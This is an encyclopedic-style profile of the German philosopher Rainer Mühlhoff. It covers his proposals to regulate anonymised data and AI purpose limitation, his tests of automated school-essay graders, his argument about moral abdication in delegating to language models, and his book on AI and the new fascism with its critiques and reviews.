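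The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) leaves the same gap, because it covers personal data and not anonymised data. A company can even meet a request to delete someone's data by anonymising the data, and then train a model with them. The regulation does require organisations to consider wider consequences before they process data in a risky way, through a data protection impact assessment. In April 2020, while Germany was discussing a coronavirus tracing app, FIfF, an association of computer professionals for peace and social responsibility, published its own assessment, which Mühlhoff co-wrote. He had already spoken at FIfF's 2018 conference, and the association printed his talk as *Digitale Entmündigung* (2019). Three years after the assessment, he called such assessments comparatively unwieldy and expected that the exemption for anonymous data would limit them too.

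Mühlhoff proposes to regulate anonymised data much as the GDPR regulates personal data. Legislators would list permitted purposes, such as health research and spam filtering. Affected groups and society at large would gain rights to inspect a model and to have it corrected or deleted, even before it has harmed a particular person.

He worked out one part of this with the lawyer Hannah Ruschemeier. Purpose limitation is the rule that an organisation may use data only for the purpose for which it collected them. *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* (Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier 2024) describes patients who agree to the use of their data in clinical research. They argue that current law would let someone later reuse the anonymised data, or a model trained on them, to set insurance prices or screen job applicants. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier want everyone who trains a model to state its purpose and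 use it only for that. In a June 2025 talk at the Oxford Internet Institute, they still described such reuse as a blind spot of both the GDPR and the EU's AI Act (Ruschemeier and Mühlhoff 2025).

Mühlhoff says people often mistake his plan for a ban on all use of anonymised data. He replies that the GDPR also forbids processing personal data in general but allows reasonable exceptions, and that research and business have carried on. Enforcement is a more serious difficulty, as he conceded in 2021. An insurer can call a predicted illness a "risk coefficient", or build a system that outputs only yes or no, so that outsiders can't tell what it predicts. He therefore wants independent audits, and has suggested that companies register their models with a supervisory body and get its approval before training them. This could work for a large insurer, but it would be much harder to control a model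 that has already spread to many users.

Purpose limitation also suits a model with one task better than a general one. Without training a model, an employer can ask an existing large language model what an applicant's posts reveal about her health. The rule permits this if the developer has given the model's purpose as "answering questions", but requiring a narrow purpose would forbid most of what people now do with such models. For general models, the law would need to restrict particular uses, such as judging the health of job applicants, whatever the model's original purpose.

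## What has he done and argued as professor in Osnabrück?

Mühlhoff belongs to both the Institute of Philosophy and the Institute of Cognitive Science at Osnabrück. The claim that his professorship was the first in Germany for the ethics of AI comes from a 2022 article in the local newspaper, the *Neue Osnabrücker Zeitung*. His research group, "Ethics and Critical Theories of AI", covers more than his own subjects. The doctoral projects he lists include one on social chatbots and another on how AI is connected to the climate crisis.

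In 2022 he won the university's Hans Mühlenhoff Prize for his introductory lecture on the ethics of AI. He also gave that year's University Speech, "The Power of Data", and in 2023 published a German book with the same title, *Die Macht der Daten*. The same year, he and Theresa Willem published an article examining how medical researchers use Facebook advertisements to find patients for clinical studies. According to Mühlhoff, such targeted advertising helps Facebook predict medical information about all its other users.

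Mühlhoff has kept ties to Berlin. He was an associate researcher at the Weizenbaum Institute, which studies the networked society, from 2023 to 2025, and he is still affiliated with the Einstein Center Digital Future. By November 2026 his website also listed the Institute of Medical Informatics at the Charité, Berlin's university hospital, but not his role there. Outside Berlin, he was a visiting fellow at the Oxford Internet Institute in the winter of 2025–26.

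The DFG funds a project on collective privacy that he runs with Ruschemeier, and the federal research ministry funds his group's project on AI and democracy. In *Symposium*, Mühlhoff (2026) published the programme for a meeting of the democracy project in October, which included sessions on AI at the EU's borders and on how far a state can automate its administration.

### Testing an automatic grader

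Fobizz, a German company, sells AI tools to schools. By its own account, more than 500,000 teachers used its services in 2024, and three German states had bought licences. Rhineland-Palatinate paid €1.75 million a year for its licence. One of the tools marked homework and suggested improvements. Mühlhoff and Marte Henningsen (2024) tested this tool in *Chatbots im Schulunterricht*, which they published in December and also presented at the Chaos Computer Club's congress.

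They assembled ten texts responding to a school assignment on the voting age. One was very good, some were short and weak, one missed the topic, one contained false claims, one was a refusal to do the assignment, and ChatGPT had written another. They had the tool mark each text several times by the same criteria. In a second series of tests, they revised texts as the tool suggested and resubmitted them.

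The marks often seemed random. According to heise online's *38C3*, one text's marks ranged from 1 to 14 points on the German upper-school scale of 0 to 15. The tool missed a simple false claim in all five runs. Following its advice did not reliably raise the mark, and only the ChatGPT text received top marks.

Critics later objected that Mühlhoff had not calculated how reliable such marks were overall. Mühlhoff (2026) replied in September with *Rebuttal zu unseren Studien über KI-Korrektur- und Feedbacktools für den Schulunterricht*. The usual measure is the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in the marks that comes from differences between the texts rather than from marking the same text again. For Fobizz he gives 0.718, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.479 to 0.904. He attaches little weight to the figure, because a collection of very good and very bad texts is easy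 to keep in roughly the right order.

Random variation is also easier to fix. By the standard formula, the average of five marks would have a reliability of 5 × 0.718 / (1 + 4 × 0.718), or about 0.93. But averaging cannot remove an error that the tool makes every time, so the overlooked false claim is more worrying.

Fobizz's tool ran on the models of 2024, which are now well out of date. Mühlhoff and Henningsen blamed its faults on inherent limitations of large language models and did not expect fundamental improvements soon. In *Automatisierte Korrektur mit KI?*, Mühlhoff and Sean Quägwer (2026) found similar trouble in two more recent products, FelloFish and Edaira. FelloFish's scores for the same text differed by up to 24 percentage points, and Edaira's by up to 35. In August 2026 Fobizz stopped offering its grader by default. The company said a year and a half of development had not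 solved the problem, which it called a structural limitation of the technology in its current form.

Even so, "inherent" was too strong. Mühlhoff cites a 2026 study in which a specially trained version of GPT-4o, a model from 2024, agreed with human markers almost as closely as they agreed with each other on 1,768 texts by American primary school pupils. He now says that his tests prove particular faults in particular products, but don't show how often these faults occur or whether they affect every possible system. He also concedes that one ChatGPT text cannot show a general preference for AI writing.

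In May 2025 the Green group in Bremen's parliament asked the state government, the Bremer Senat, about the study. The Senat replied in *KI-Korrekturhilfe von Fobizz bei Evaluation durchgefallen* (2025) that teachers may use AI to help word their feedback but may not delegate grading to it. The Senat checks the tools it provides centrally, but said it could not evaluate every tool on the market. Mühlhoff thinks this leaves schools testing unfinished products for start-ups, and wants public buyers to insist on independent tests first.

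### Why should ethics begin with power?

Mühlhoff's lectures in Osnabrück became *The Ethics of AI* (2025), an open-access textbook that presents his whole approach. In *Neues Buch erschienen*, his announcement of the book, he writes that there is no ethics of AI without a concept of power. The book combines his work on human-aided AI and interface design with the history of cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century science of control and feedback. He calls for stricter regulation and collective responsibility, and ends with a manifesto.

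Mühlhoff criticizes the idea that engineers can fix every bias by technical means. With better training data, a model that predicts job applicants' illnesses might become as accurate for women as for men, but it would still violate the applicants' predictive privacy. If ethicists looked only for unequal error rates, they would count such a model as a success.

In the manifesto Mühlhoff also wants to move beyond debates about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. He asks instead which people, and what they stand to gain. At a data protection authority's event in November 2025, he applied this approach to companies that collect training data from the web. According to heise online's *Philosopher*, he said that it matters who is processing the data, for whose interests, and whether the processing is proportionate. These questions are a good reason to study ownership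 and regulation, but they don't justify neglecting alignment, because a democratic government that had taken control of the AI companies would still need their systems to do what it intended.

He is equally doubtful about keeping a "human in the loop" to approve each automated decision, since in practice people don't have time to check. He developed this worry in "From delegation to moral abdication" (2026), an article on how people use large language models. Regulators often sort uses by sector, such as education or health. In *New open-access article*, Mühlhoff proposes looking at the actual prompts and asking how much judgement the user hands over and how much control the user keeps over the knowledge the model draws on.

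A teacher who asks a model to correct the spelling in her own comments delegates very little. If she gives it her notes on an essay and asks for a summary, she still decides what it works from and can compare the result with the notes. If she uploads the essay and asks for a mark, the model makes the judgement, based on whatever it learned about essays in training. The screen may look much the same in all three cases. Mühlhoff's own case studies are automated grading and a public authority's use of a model in ending contracts. He argues that in both, the interface and the institution hide how much judgement people have given up.

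He concludes that using a language model is defensible only if it is used as a tool. The user has to control the underlying knowledge, judge independently and be able to justify the decision. Otherwise delegation may turn into "moral abdication".

This works well for marks and contracts, where the person affected is owed reasons. The demand for control over the knowledge is harder to defend in general. A programmer can test code without knowing what the model drew on to write it, and a mathematician can check a proof the same way. In such cases it is enough that someone can check the result, which people can often do without controlling the source.

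### What does he mean by the new fascism?

Donald Trump began his second term as US president in January 2025 and put Elon Musk in charge of a new Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE). Musk and his engineers took over computer systems at one agency after another. Re:publica's *#rp26 speaker Rainer Mühlhoff* quotes Mühlhoff's description of their methods as "a combination of surprise, intimidation and hacker tactics". On 9 February he published an essay on the *Verfassungsblog*, a German website on constitutional law. Its English version is called "The New Fascism Is Here – And Big Tech Is Running It".

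He describes the takeover in three steps. Musk's people enter the agencies and place allies in key positions. They then link and analyse data that the agencies had kept apart. Finally, the government uses the combined data in ways that were impossible before. Mühlhoff feared that it would use predictive analytics to sort marginalised people by their expected behaviour, with consequences ranging from social scoring to targeted killing.

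Trump had been in office for less than three weeks, so much of this was a forecast. The second step looked realistic by April, when the *New York Times* reported that Trump wanted to merge the government's data. The worst outcomes Mühlhoff names are possible uses of such data, and he cannot show that anyone was planning them.

Mühlhoff calls AI a "Menschensortiertechnologie", a technology for sorting people. He used the term again in a Swiss television interview, which he announced in *Bei SRF Sternstunde Philosophie* (Mühlhoff, 2026). When an official decides whether to stop someone's unemployment benefit, the official applies the law to what that person has done, and the person can appeal. A predictive system instead estimates what she will do from how similar people behaved. Mühlhoff calls this a change from deciding a case to betting on it, according to *Künstliche Intelligenz und der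 neue Faschismus*, a review named after the book it discusses. Its author, Patrick Mokre of the Vienna Chamber of Labour, which represents employees, adds that the state then treats its citizens as customers. The idea extends Mühlhoff's earlier objection to employers who treat a probability as a fact about an applicant.

He and Ruschemeier returned to the subject in 2026 with an essay on Palantir, the data analysis company that Peter Thiel co-founded. Palantir sells governments platforms for combining and searching their data. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier call these platforms "a new operating system of the state", because proprietary software becomes part of how the state makes decisions.

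In *Künstliche Intelligenz und der neue Faschismus* ("Artificial Intelligence and the New Fascism"), published in July 2025, Mühlhoff argues that the American far right becomes potentially fascist through its alliance with elitist ideas from the technology industry, and that AI holds the two together. In a review with the same title, the political scientist Thomas Walli (2025) summarises Mühlhoff's working definition, under which fascism rejects democracy and equality, is disposed to violence and uses technology as an instrument of power.

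The last feature is unusual. Mühlhoff's historical example is the American company IBM, whose punch-card machines helped the Nazi regime record and sort the population. His present-day examples go beyond surveillance. At the November 2025 event he discussed AI-generated political propaganda whose creators don't hide that it is artificial. He thinks such images are meant to demonstrate power, so exposing them as fakes achieves little.

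The alliance also has theorists, such as Curtis Yarvin, an American blogger who wants to replace democracy with states run like companies, each under a chief executive. Only shareholders would vote, and everyone else would be a customer without political rights. His admirers include Thiel and Vice-President JD Vance.

Mühlhoff treats the current AI boom as the third since the 1960s and saw no reason why it shouldn't end in disappointment like the others. It hasn't so far, and the systems have improved rapidly since he wrote. His political argument still holds, because he was most afraid of what governments and companies would rebuild around AI before any disappointment came, and sorting people with AI becomes more tempting if the systems work well.

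### His case against longtermism

Mühlhoff also finds anti-democratic ideas in longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time, and in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good. He adopts the term TESCREAL from the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres. The term groups longtermism and effective altruism with five other movements, including transhumanism, which wants to improve human bodies and minds through technology. On this account, all seven share an interest in artificial general intelligence, AI that could do any intellectual task a person can.

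According to Mokre, Mühlhoff argues that longtermism could justify almost any injustice today if it speeds up the settlement of the galaxy, because longtermism counts a life in a thousand years as much as one now, and settlement would make vastly more lives possible. By the same account, effective altruism began with charitable giving, but its supporters soon wanted to reorganise civil society on technocratic and free-market lines. In his 2025 talk, Mühlhoff saw "a certain fascistoid potential" where promises of technological salvation are combined with a desire for political power.

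He also criticizes warnings that AI could destroy humanity. According to the publisher's text, which he reproduces in *New Book “AI and the New Fascism” (Reclam Verlag)*, speculation about "salvation or annihilation" distracts the public from the harm AI is already doing. On this view, predictions of doom and of paradise both make the technology seem more powerful and draw attention away from exploited workers and people whom AI systems have misclassified.

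Longtermists have an answer to the first charge. The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, wrote in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that calculations which justify harming people for good consequences are almost never correct in practice. He also thinks it is plausibly wrong to do harm even when it would bring about the best outcome. This answer rules out the inference Mühlhoff fears by adding a limit to longtermism, so someone who accepts the numbers but rejects the limit could still reach the same conclusion.

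The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the charge of distraction in experiments published in 2025, in which they showed 10,800 people news headlines about AI. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias. This is good evidence about readers, but weaker evidence about governments and funders, who have limited time and money to divide between the two concerns.

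Neither MacAskill nor Hoes and Gilardi were replying to Mühlhoff. Mokre does mention a public objection to the label TESCREAL, which Mühlhoff uses. The objection is that nobody can say who its "cosmists" are supposed to be.

A larger problem is that the label groups opponents together. Many people who warn of catastrophe want to slow AI down, but the investor Marc Andreessen, whom Walli names among the technology magnates helping Trump, listed "existential risk" among the enemies of progress in a 2023 manifesto. Mokre himself thinks that believers in these ideas are marginal in both the technology industry and Trump's government, and that money and personal ties matter more. If Mokre is right, Mühlhoff could drop most of his case against longtermism without weakening his account of Musk, Thiel and the state.

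### Prizes, translations and the word "fascism"

The book reached a far larger audience than anything Mühlhoff had written before. By November 2026 it had spent 50 weeks on *Der Spiegel*'s list of bestselling non-fiction paperbacks. The Friedrich Ebert Foundation, which is close to Germany's Social Democrats, chose it as "The Political Book 2026". The annual prize, Mühlhoff explains in *Book Prize “The Political Book 2026”*, is for non-fiction that helps the public understand politics and stimulates democratic debate. An expanded German edition followed in June 2026 and a French translation in September. Pluto Press announced an English translation for November.

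Reviewers in academic journals liked Mühlhoff's subject better than his definition of fascism. Walli, who teaches in Innsbruck, points out that Mühlhoff relies on essays by Umberto Eco, Paul Mason and Michela Murgia and largely ignores decades of research on fascism, including Hannah Arendt's work on totalitarian rule and Roger Griffin's idea that fascists promise the rebirth of a nation. But Walli agrees that earlier theories have neglected technology, and credits Mühlhoff with drawing attention to it.

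Mokre goes further and finds the definition too broad to separate fascists from other right-wing movements, or even the right from the left, because all governments use technology to exercise power. Mühlhoff's test of violence refers to violence outside the state's lawful monopoly, and Mokre notes that this distinction becomes unclear once fascists run the state. He also finds no account of economic interests, such as hostility to organised labour. In the last chapter, Mühlhoff calls fascism a disposition of character and its political effects, not a particular political system, which moves him even further from theories based on economic interests.

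The point about left and right is the weakest of these, because the definition as Walli gives it includes rejecting equality, and most left-wing movements at least profess to want equality. The others are harder to answer. Mühlhoff says he does not aim to define fascism, but he needs a definition to claim that the United States is moving towards fascism rather than another form of authoritarian rule. A reader who rejects the word can still accept what he says about the merging of government data and the sorting of citizens. The word matters more for his remedy, an alliance of the left and conservatives to defend the rule of law, because it is meant to persuade people who disagree about nearly everything else that they face a common danger.
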